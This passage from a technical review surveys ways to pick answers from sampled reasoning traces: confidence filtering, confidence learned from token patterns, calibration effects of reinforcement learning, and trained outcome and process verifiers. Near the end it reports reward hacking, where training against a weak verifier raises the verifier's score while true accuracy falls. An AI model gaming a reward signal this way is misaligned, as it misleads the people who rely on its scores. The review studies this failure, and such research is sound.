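Fu and colleagues tested these rules on five open reasoning models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. They generated 4,096 complete traces per problem, drew 512 of them at random, applied each rule, and repeated the draw 64 times. The problems came from GPQA Diamond and four contests: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad. These are some of the accuracies with tail confidence, in percent:

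| Model and contest | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 80.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Average of all 23 combinations tested | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

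The best-known of these results, the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% on the AIME, is a gain of less than one problem out of 30. In most of the 64 repetitions, majority voting failed on about one problem, and filtering corrected the answer. DeepSeek-8B's gain on the HMMT is about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss there is about one. Repeating the draw 64 times makes each figure precise for these problems, but testing more problems is necessary to tell how well the results generalize.

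Weighting votes by confidence makes little difference without a hard filter. Whichever way traces were scored, it raised the average from 83.0% to at most 83.2%. In the worked example, overturning a six-to-four vote would have required the minority's average confidence to be more than 50% higher than the majority's, and a vote among 512 traces is often more lopsided than that.

The top-10% filter on tail confidence beat majority voting in 16 of the 23 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. But most of the total gain comes from DeepSeek-8B. The other four models gained an average of less than 0.4 points over 18 combinations, which is small compared with the swings in individual results. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 6.6 points on AIME 2024 but lost 6.9 on AIME 2025, so its 2024 result would have been a poor guide to using the filter in 2025.

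Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, as in the reversed example. Stricter filters do more harm. When the researchers filtered Qwen3-8B's traces on the 2025 AIME by their lowest window, the best accuracy at any number of votes was 82.7% with the top 90% kept, 79.5% with the top half and 77.9% with the top tenth. The choice of trace score can matter as much. With a filter that kept the top 10% of traces, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the HMMT fell to 88.9% when the score was tail confidence, 92.0% when it was the lowest window and 80.3% when it was the average over the whole trace.

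The paper recommends keeping the most confident 90% of answers when stability matters most. This is safe with tail confidence, but the average gain is only 0.3 points.

### Stopping weak traces early

The lowest window has a practical advantage over the average and the tail, because the software can monitor it while the model is still writing. Once any window falls below a threshold, the final score can't rise above it again. DeepConf uses this to save computation:

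1. Generate 16 complete traces for the question and score each by its lowest window.
2. Set a threshold from those scores. The strict version, DeepConf-low, uses the 90th percentile, and the lenient one, DeepConf-high, uses the 10th.
3. Generate more traces one at a time, and stop any trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. After each trace, update the weighted vote. Stop sampling when the leading answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when the number of traces reaches the budget.

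With a budget of 512 traces, DeepConf-low used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting over 512 complete traces, across three models and four contests. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 percentage points lower to 7.8 points higher. DeepConf-high used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and its accuracy differed from majority voting's by less than 2 points. The largest reduction was with GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, where DeepConf-low used 49 million tokens instead of 323 million and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

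Confidence accounts for only part of these savings. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, voting over all 512 traces took 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces under DeepConf-low cut this to 140 million, and the rule that ends sampling at 95% agreement cut it further to 66 million. With DeepConf-high, stopping weak traces saved only about 3%, and almost all of the savings came from the agreement rule. Plain voting can use an agreement rule too, like the adaptive stopping rules of Komiyama and colleagues, so a fixed budget of 512 traces is an easy baseline for DeepConf to beat.

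DeepConf sets the threshold for each question from only 16 traces, so in DeepConf-low the threshold depends largely on the second and third most confident traces. Using so few traces lowers accuracy somewhat. On HMMT, DeepSeek-8B scored 77.6% with 16 initial traces and 78.2% with 32, compared with 79.0% when Fu and colleagues filtered the complete traces afterwards.

### Learning the pattern of confidence

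DeepConf's scores are based on an assumption about which part of a trace matters. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to find the pattern. It receives only the sequence of token confidences, without the question, the solution text, the final answer or the hidden states, which are the internal vectors from which a model computes its token probabilities. Other researchers train small classifiers called probes on those hidden states.

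They took 1,200 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and generated 128 traces per question with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used half of the questions for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. No question appeared in more than one part, so the network couldn't recognize a question by a confidence pattern it had learned in training.

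NeuralConf separated right reasoning traces from wrong ones better than tail confidence, a plain average of confidence over the final tokens, whether the tail was four tokens long or 2,048. As the tail grew longer, NeuralConf improved and then levelled off, while tail confidence often stopped improving or got worse, evidently because averaging over a long tail discards useful information about how confidence rises and falls. Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores also beat majority voting and weighting by tail confidence on several benchmarks.

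For this gain, NeuralConf needs training examples with known answers, which DeepConf doesn't. That makes it a kind of trained verifier, but it scores a solution by its confidence pattern, not its text. It therefore gives a right and a wrong solution the same score if their confidence patterns are the same.

### Sound reasoning or fluent text

A confidence score can predict which answers are correct without measuring the quality of the reasoning. Most tokens in a written solution reflect choices of wording, and smooth wording may be more common on problems the model handles well.

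Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested how far confidence depends on the logical connection between steps. They sampled ten candidates per question from each of three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. They then disrupted the connection between steps, recomputed the scores, and checked how often the highest-scoring candidate was right. There were three main disruptions:

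- In the masking test, the model scored each step without access to the earlier ones. A harsher version also hid the question.
- In the small-evaluator test, a model with only half a billion parameters computed the probabilities.
- In the shuffling test, the sentences of each solution were in random order.

Masking directly tests Kang and colleagues' explanation. If an early error lowers confidence in later steps, hiding the earlier steps should make selection worse. Kim and Kim report that such disruptions reduce accuracy by less than 1% on average, and conclude that confidence mainly measures local fluency.

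Their tables support a weaker conclusion, partly because the paper contains two sets of results that contradict each other. In the main text, Qwen3-8B's selected answers are right on 36% of GSM8K. In the appendix, the figure for the same test is 96%, which is much more plausible for grade-school problems. The appendix also agrees with itself, since two of its tables give matching averages for self-certainty. This table compares the two sets, in percent, averaging over the five benchmarks and over three scores (self-certainty, log-probability and entropy):

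| Model | Main text: intact | Small evaluator | Shuffled | Appendix: intact | Small evaluator | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 48.0 | 48.4 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 43.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.9 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 43.8 |

The figures in the main text show almost no loss, but in the appendix the average loss is 1.6 points with the small evaluator and 1.2 points with shuffling.

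Comparable masking results appear only in the main text, and they contain another error. They show Phi's average score falling from 38.8% to 31.9% under masking, the largest loss in the paper, but four of the five intact scores listed for Phi are identical to Qwen's. Using Phi's intact scores from the paper's other tables, the average is 31.9% both before and after masking. This correction strengthens Kim and Kim's argument, though these figures come from the less plausible set.

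Whether a loss of one or two points is small depends on how much accuracy choosing by confidence had added over a random pick. In one comparison by Kim and Kim, on GPQA Diamond, a random candidate from Phi was right 23.9% of the time and the most confident one was right 24.9% of the time in most of the main tables. A disruption that lowered accuracy by one point would cancel that gain. There is also little accuracy to lose on MATH-500 with Qwen, where the selected answers are right about 95% of the time. Kim and Kim ran two more tests only in that setting, rewording every step and cutting off the ends of the solutions, and neither did much harm.

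Where confidence could improve accuracy more, the order of the steps seems to matter. In the appendix, choosing among Llama's solutions to MATH-500 by self-certainty gives 52.2% accuracy with the steps in order and 46.2% with the steps shuffled. Choosing among Phi's by log-probability gives 49.0% in order and 42.6% shuffled. A model with half a billion parameters can reproduce most of the signal, so fluency probably accounts for much of it, but the drop from shuffling suggests that fluency doesn't account for all of it.

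Kim and Kim also propose a fix, which subtracts half of the masked score from the ordinary one to remove the part due to fluency. This raises average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.1% in the main text's results but lowers it from 58.6% to 55.3% in the appendix's. A separate test in the appendix varies the fraction subtracted, and subtracting half is worse than subtracting nothing for all three models.

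### When the most confident trace reasons worse

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, graded the reasoning itself. They had each of nine open models generate 16 traces per question on six benchmarks, and defined a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least probable 10% of tokens. For 50 questions per model and benchmark, they compared the most confident trace with a random one of the other 15.

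GPT-4o-mini graded both traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (no contradictions or hidden leaps), coherence, usefulness of the steps and factual accuracy. In a separate check on 500 traces, its grades were within one point of a human's 78% of the time. The second column below shows the average difference between the two traces on a scale of 0 to 100. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers among all traces and among the most confident tenth.

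| Model | Reasoning, most confident minus random | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | +5.0 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.5 | 56.2 | 68.0 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | 50.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.3 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −3.5 | 58.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −9.2 | 66.0 | 64.5 |
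| Gemma-7B | −12.3 | 27.9 | 15.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | −13.4 | 74.9 | 79.3 |

For five of the nine models, picking the most confident trace gave worse reasoning than picking at random. For three of these (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B), the most confident tenth was also less accurate than the average trace, so a top-10% filter on their traces would probably do harm.

The accuracy columns pool traces from many questions, so they are weaker evidence about choosing among candidates for one question. The comparison of reasoning avoids this problem because both traces answer the same question. About 77% of the variance in confidence was between traces for the same question, so confidence doesn't just measure how easy the question is.

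A Phi-4-Reasoning trace can have high confidence and a right answer but still get a low grade. One problem asks how many pages per day someone reads if they finish a 249-page book in three days. The model divides 249 by 3, gets 83, and then writes variations of a sentence about producing the final answer for another 8,600 characters. Each repetition makes the next one more predictable, which raises the trace's confidence. This repetition could also seriously distort DeepConf's tail score, since a loop of that length would fill most of the 2,048-token window.

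Low confidence doesn't always indicate difficulty. Pathak and colleagues found that many of the least probable tokens were words like "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", where several openings would work equally well. Others, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", did mark difficulty. Fu and colleagues similarly associate low-confidence stretches with words like "wait" and "think again". But a model also writes those words when it stops to correct a mistake, so a filter on the lowest-confidence window may discard a trace in which the model caught its error.

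The user can remove loops from a trace before scoring it, and can check on questions with known answers whether the most confident candidates are right more often than randomly chosen ones. This check has to be done separately for each model because the results above differ so much between models.

### How reinforcement learning changes confidence

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on correctness. The model writes several solutions to a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives each solution a reward r of 1 or 0 and adjusts the solution's probability in proportion to (r − m)/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A wrong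 solution gets the same penalty whether the model wrote it with high or low confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured confidence before and after training Qwen3-8B this way, with its thinking mode off. On the 2024 AIME, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, but not enough to justify the higher confidence. Among groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy, the gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

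These confidence values can't be directly compared with DeepConf's. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the response's tokens. That product would be small for a long solution, since even 1,000 tokens at 0.999 each give only 0.37. Their averages are near 0.9, so they probably adjusted for length in some way.

They also argue that training on correctness alone must concentrate all of the probability on a single right solution, but their proof doesn't establish this. Training aims to maximize the total probability of all right solutions, so a model that divides its probability among ten right solutions does just as well as one that always writes the same one. Concentration is only one of many optimal outcomes, but nothing in the training goal prevents it, and the measurements show that confidence did become more concentrated.

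Higher confidence doesn't necessarily make a filter worse, because a filter uses only the ranking of the answers. It does bring weighted voting closer to plain voting, because the weights become more alike. The ranking got only slightly worse. AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks and rose on the fifth. Ma and colleagues list an overall fall from 0.796 to 0.749, but 0.796 seems to be a copying error, because the five benchmark results average 0.776. Using that average, the fall is 0.027.

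Pathak and colleagues noticed a pattern that suggests the opposite. In their data, the models whose reasoning improved under stricter confidence filtering had been trained with reinforcement learning, and those whose reasoning got worse had not. They call this suggestive because the models also differ in size, design and training data. Ma and colleagues compared one model before and after training, which gives stronger evidence of the training's effect, but only for that model.

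Three proposed fixes change the training. CCGSPG adjusts GRPO's updates according to token-level confidence. RLCR has the model state its confidence as a number and adds a penalty for the squared difference between that number and the answer's correctness. DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, also has the model state its confidence after the answer, but it trains the solution and the stated confidence on separate rewards.

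They argue that the separation is necessary because the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. Reducing overconfidence means making high-confidence solutions less probable, which lowers accuracy if those solutions are also more often right. In the table, accuracy and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy) are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Training | Type of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
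|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.736 |
| CCGSPG | token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.914 |

DCPO has the best results, but it repairs only the stated confidence, so DeepConf would still have to use the unrepaired token probabilities. CCGSPG improves the token probabilities. Its average AUROC over the five benchmarks is 0.815, compared with 0.749 for GRPO, but its accuracy is 2.8 points lower. Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the token statistics of the unchanged GRPO model. Its average AUROC was 0.575, worse than that of the raw token probabilities, so NeuralConf's success on one model may not carry over to others.

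A vote could weight answers by DCPO's stated confidence, but how well that works depends on the training target. The target combines whether the solution was right with the share of right solutions in its group. The share is steadier and improves calibration, but it is the same for every solution to a question, so it can't help a selector tell right solutions from wrong ones. If two of eight solutions are right, the share is 0.25 for all eight.

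## Scoring answers with a trained verifier

Unlike NeuralConf, most trained verifiers are language models that use the full text of a solution, so they can give a low score to a wrong solution even when it is fluent and confident. Training a verifier requires labeled solutions, and many of the differences between verifiers come from how their developers obtained the labels.

### Labels from final answers

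Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K along with a recipe for outcome reward models that later work has largely followed:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on 7,500 problems with written solutions. Two passes through the data are enough, because the variety of its solutions collapses with longer training.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
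3. Train a second model to predict the label from the question and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

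The usual training loss is cross-entropy. If y is the label and r is the predicted probability that the solution is correct, the loss for one solution is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

The log loss for a correct solution is 0.11 if the verifier gives it a score of 0.9, and 2.30 if the verifier gives it 0.1. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error (y − r)² instead and found that the choice of loss made a negligible difference.

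Picking the best candidate requires only the right order, and a pairwise ranking loss trains for that directly. If s⁺ is the score of a correct solution and s⁻ the score of an incorrect one, a common form is

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so scores trained this way aren't probabilities and need calibration before a user can rely on them to decide whether to trust an answer.

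### Labels for every step

A label on the final answer doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. They mostly showed the labelers wrong solutions that the current verifier scored highly, since each contained at least one error the verifier had missed. In a simulation, a similar strategy needed about 2.6 times less data than labeling solutions at random.

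The loss for a process reward model is the same cross-entropy, summed over the steps. Lightman and colleagues' process verifier chose a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, selecting from 1,860 solutions per problem. It did much better than their outcome verifier, which was only slightly ahead of majority voting. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the process verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

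The two verifiers had different training sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process verifier in place of human labelers and trained small verifiers on the same solutions with three kinds of label. Step labels worked best, followed by a single label for the whole solution from the large verifier, and then by labels from checking the final answer. The last two probably differ because an answer key marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

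Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels computed from automatic continuations. A model called the completer takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times. The step's *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches the known answer, and its *soft label* is the share that do. If three of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Choosing among 256 candidates per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the resulting process verifier picked the correct answer on 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for voting.

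### What the labels miss

An automatic label measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In the earlier counting problem, a solution might leave out adding back the multiples of 10. If one of eight continuations corrects the omission, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. A correct step on a hard problem can also get a 0 because all eight continuations fail later.

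Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that 86% of the hard labels based on four continuations were right. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because they gave the completer more chances to recover from a wrong step. The labels are much less accurate on harder material. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K, and only 61% to 67% matched. Larger completers didn't fix this. Labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters were 63.1% accurate, and those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion were 65.5% accurate.

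To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues first use another language model to find continuations that succeed only by revising the step in question, and count them as failures. This raises label accuracy to between 67% and 71%. They then train a verifier, replace the labels that differ most from its predictions with those predictions, and train again. This second correction could also reinforce the verifier's own mistakes. For best-of-8 on four mathematics benchmarks, a verifier trained on the raw labels averaged 71.5%, below the 72.7% the generator achieved with a single greedy answer. The two corrections raised the verifier's average to 75.9%, almost the same as majority voting at 75.8%. The oracle selector would have scored 81.8%.

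Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared automatic labels with labels from people and from a language model judge. They tested the verifiers trained on each kind of label on best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

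| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The verifier that was best at finding errors was the worst at picking answers, though the differences in picking were small and all three verifiers scored below majority voting (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that best-of-N tests grade only the final answer, so a verifier loses points if it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty steps. In a sample of solutions with right answers, they found such faults more often on harder benchmarks. Even a correct answer key is therefore a worse source of labels for hard problems than for easy ones.

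They fixed this by keeping only the solutions where the automatic labels and the model judge agreed on the location of the error. A process verifier with 72 billion parameters trained on this data reached 69.3% on best-of-8, compared with 68.9% for an outcome verifier of the same size and 74.7% for the oracle selector. The two verifiers closed 36% and 32% of the gap between majority voting and the oracle. Step labels made a bigger difference in finding errors, where the process verifier had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench and the outcome verifier had 38.9. When a solution had a right answer but a wrong step, the process verifier found the error 58% of the time, while most earlier open process verifiers found it less than 30% of the time. So the two kinds of verifier may be about equally good for a user who wants only a correct final number, but a user who will rely on the argument has more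 reason to use a process verifier.

The outcome verifier's ability to find some wrong steps without step labels fits an earlier result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that verifiers trained on outcomes came to approximate step-by-step feedback in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. According to the paper, this link is probably weaker in other fields.

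All of these methods depend on problems with known answers. Outcome labels and automatic continuations need an answer key, and even Lightman and colleagues' human labelers could see the correct final answers.

### From step scores to one score

A process verifier gives a solution several scores, and best-of-N needs one. The common rules are to take the minimum, the product or the last step's score. In this made-up example with three four-step solutions, each rule picks a different one:

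| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.65** | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95, 0.40, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.34 | **0.99** |

Solution A is mildly doubtful throughout, B has one questionable step, and C has a step that is probably wrong but a final answer that the verifier rates highly.

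If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product also penalizes length, since four steps at 0.95 give 0.81 and ten give 0.60. The minimum penalizes length less, but it treats a solution with one weak step the same as a solution with five equally weak ones. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two methods, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

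How the step scores are combined matters more for verifiers trained on automatic continuations. Each of their scores estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same doubt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these verifiers, while the product and the minimum worked better for verifiers trained on labels from people or a model judge. Using only the last score makes a process verifier work much like an outcome verifier. Some process verifiers also work this way when the minimum is used. In four of the open ones that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum often depended on the final answer.

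### Verifiers that write a critique

The verifiers described so far are discriminative, which means they output scores without explanation. A generative verifier first writes a critique, which lets it redo a calculation or test an answer before giving a verdict. To build one, a developer can have a strong model critique solutions already known to be right or wrong, discard the critiques that reach the wrong verdict, and fine-tune a smaller model on the rest. The score can be the probability the verifier assigns to the word "correct" after its critique, or the share of several critiques that end in that verdict.

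*PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 system that writes a critique of each step before labeling it, and extends the idea to answers that rely on retrieved documents. For these answers, the critique has to check both the step's logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. A verifier can be called "generative" without writing a critique. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the term for one that outputs only a label token for each step.

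Verifiers seem to do much better when they reason before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared their trained verifiers on ProcessBench with OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they only prompted to find errors. It had an F1 of 87.9, compared with 78.3 for their best trained verifier. But according to *VeriGate* (2026), generative and discriminative process verifiers are both vulnerable to bias and to solutions unlike their training data. Averaging many critiques removes only the random part of the error, as in Buvanesh and colleagues' analysis of repeated scoring.

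### Why more candidates can mean a worse pick

A verifier that is right about almost every candidate can still pick wrong answers from a large pool. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are correct and score 0.90. Another 69% are wrong and score 0.30, and the last 1% are wrong but score 0.99 because the verifier misses their errors. A correct solution outscores a wrong one 69 times out of 70, for an AUROC of 0.99. But best-of-N returns a correct solution only if the pool contains at least one correct solution and none of the 1%. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

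| Candidates | Best-of-N is right | At least one candidate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 5% | nearly 100% |

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution that a process verifier missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The problem asks how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same color and answers 1/6. But Bob has two balls of that color to choose from, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

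On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem, then began to fall. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found that adding candidates lowered accuracy with 7-billion-parameter verifiers but raised it with 70-billion-parameter ones. Lightman and colleagues found that, on the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome verifier got slightly worse with more candidates but the process verifier didn't.

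The decline also occurs outside mathematics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested an imperfect verifier for selecting robot actions. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. However, that group was chosen because it showed the effect strongly. Over all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with 1 candidate to 47.0% with 75, and a perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%.

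Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the decline happens. Best-of-N returns a correct solution only if the highest score among the correct solutions beats the highest score among the wrong ones. With few candidates, this depends mostly on which group has the higher average. With many, it depends on which group has more extreme high scores. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, and the correct ones have a higher mean but a smaller spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

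N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.6, N* is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 3,000. N* is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the estimated spreads, and it is a rough scale, not the exact best number of candidates.

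Yano and colleagues use N* to decide when to stop sampling. Because a user doesn't know which candidates are correct, the method fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores and assumes that the higher-scoring curve represents the correct solutions. That assumption fails when a user most needs protection, which is when the verifier gives high scores to an error that candidates share.

Other remedies rely less on the single top score. Cobbe and colleagues took a majority vote among the highest-ranked solutions, which worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200. This works if the solutions that exploit the verifier's mistakes are rare and end in different answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-N is not optimal in general and proposes "inference-time pessimism", which limits how much an extreme score can influence the choice.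 The results of Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest using a larger verifier, which takes more compute.

Reinforcement learning against a verifier is riskier than choosing from a pool, because training makes the solutions that the verifier overrates more common. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 steps of training against a deliberately weakened verifier brought the verifier's score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871. This problem can happen even when a verifier does well on a fixed test. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one such mathematics verifier, whose scores diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 rounds of training.

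Such training can also make a verifier less useful for selecting answers. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a verifier that picked correct answers to 37.3% of MATH problems from a 7-billion-parameter generator's candidates, compared with 35.1% for voting. After they trained the generator by reinforcement learning with step scores, the verifier got 41.1% and voting got 42.3%. The researchers suggest that the original verifier was too weak for the improved generator. Users should therefore compare a verifier with voting again whenever the generator changes.

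### Correct solutions in an unfamiliar form

A verifier can also reject valid solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested for this with equations as simple as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 7 and divides by 2 to get x = −6. An altered solution might first double both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is unnecessary but valid. Other alterations included adding the same term to both sides, and squaring both sides and then checking the candidates in the original equation.

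The test had 1,080 standard and 1,080 altered solutions. In each set, a third were correct, a third contained an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third contained an error but still reached the right answer. Three open models, prompted to act as verifiers, had to decide whether the final answer satisfied the equation, whether every step was valid, and which step contained the first error.

GPT-OSS 20B correctly judged whether the steps were valid for 98.2% of the standard solutions but only 54.1% of the altered ones. It rejected 76% of the altered solutions that were entirely correct, and the other two models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning, rejected 84% and 85%. These errors occurred in elementary algebra, where the models have surely seen every operation many times. If this also happens on hard problems, where a correct solution may need an unusual approach, a verifier could discard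 the few correct candidates.

Mazdarani and Toxtli also had each model judge every solution seven times and took the majority verdict. On the altered solutions, voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy at judging final answers from 76.30% to 32.04%. Calling every final answer correct would have scored 66.7%. They conclude that voting reinforces a model's systematic mistakes.

Voting can't explain most of this drop. If a vote of seven is right on only 32% of solutions, the individual verdicts can be right on at most about 46%, so at least 30 of the 44 lost points must come from another difference between the two tests. The single verdicts used deterministic decoding and the seven votes used sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which is a small change for such a large effect. The voted verdicts also contradict each other. For the correct altered solutions, the vote reported no wrong step in 96% of cases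 but called the solution valid in only 19%. One possible cause is that many of the sampled responses were malformed and the scoring program handled the three questions differently. This problem doesn't affect the high rate of false rejections, which comes from the single verdicts.

Fine-tuning changed both the accuracy and the effect of voting. One version of GPT-OSS 20B trained on 27,000 labeled solutions. Another trained on 4,000 solutions with explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash, after the researchers had removed explanations that contradicted the correct labels. These are the accuracies on the altered solutions, in percent:

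| Version | Final answer: one verdict | Seven votes | All steps: one verdict | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 32.0 | 54.1 | 31.1 |
| Trained on labels | 73.3 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 47.6 |
| Trained on explanations | 84.4 | 83.7 | 76.9 | 66.2 |

Training on explanations nearly eliminated the loss from voting on the first question and raised the share of valid altered solutions that the model accepted from 24% to 95%. But the model became too lenient. It rejected only 57% of the altered solutions that had a wrong step and a right answer, down from 72%. Its accuracy on the final answers of standard solutions also fell, from 97.7% to 77.3%. The best method depended on the model. After training on explanations, Phi-4-Reasoning scored 96.8% on the steps of altered solutions, but Qwen3-14B's score fell from 52.7% to 41.9%. Each result comes from a single training run.

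### Training on planted errors

A developer who plants an error knows exactly where it is, and so needs neither human labelers nor automatic continuations. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, did this with logic problems:

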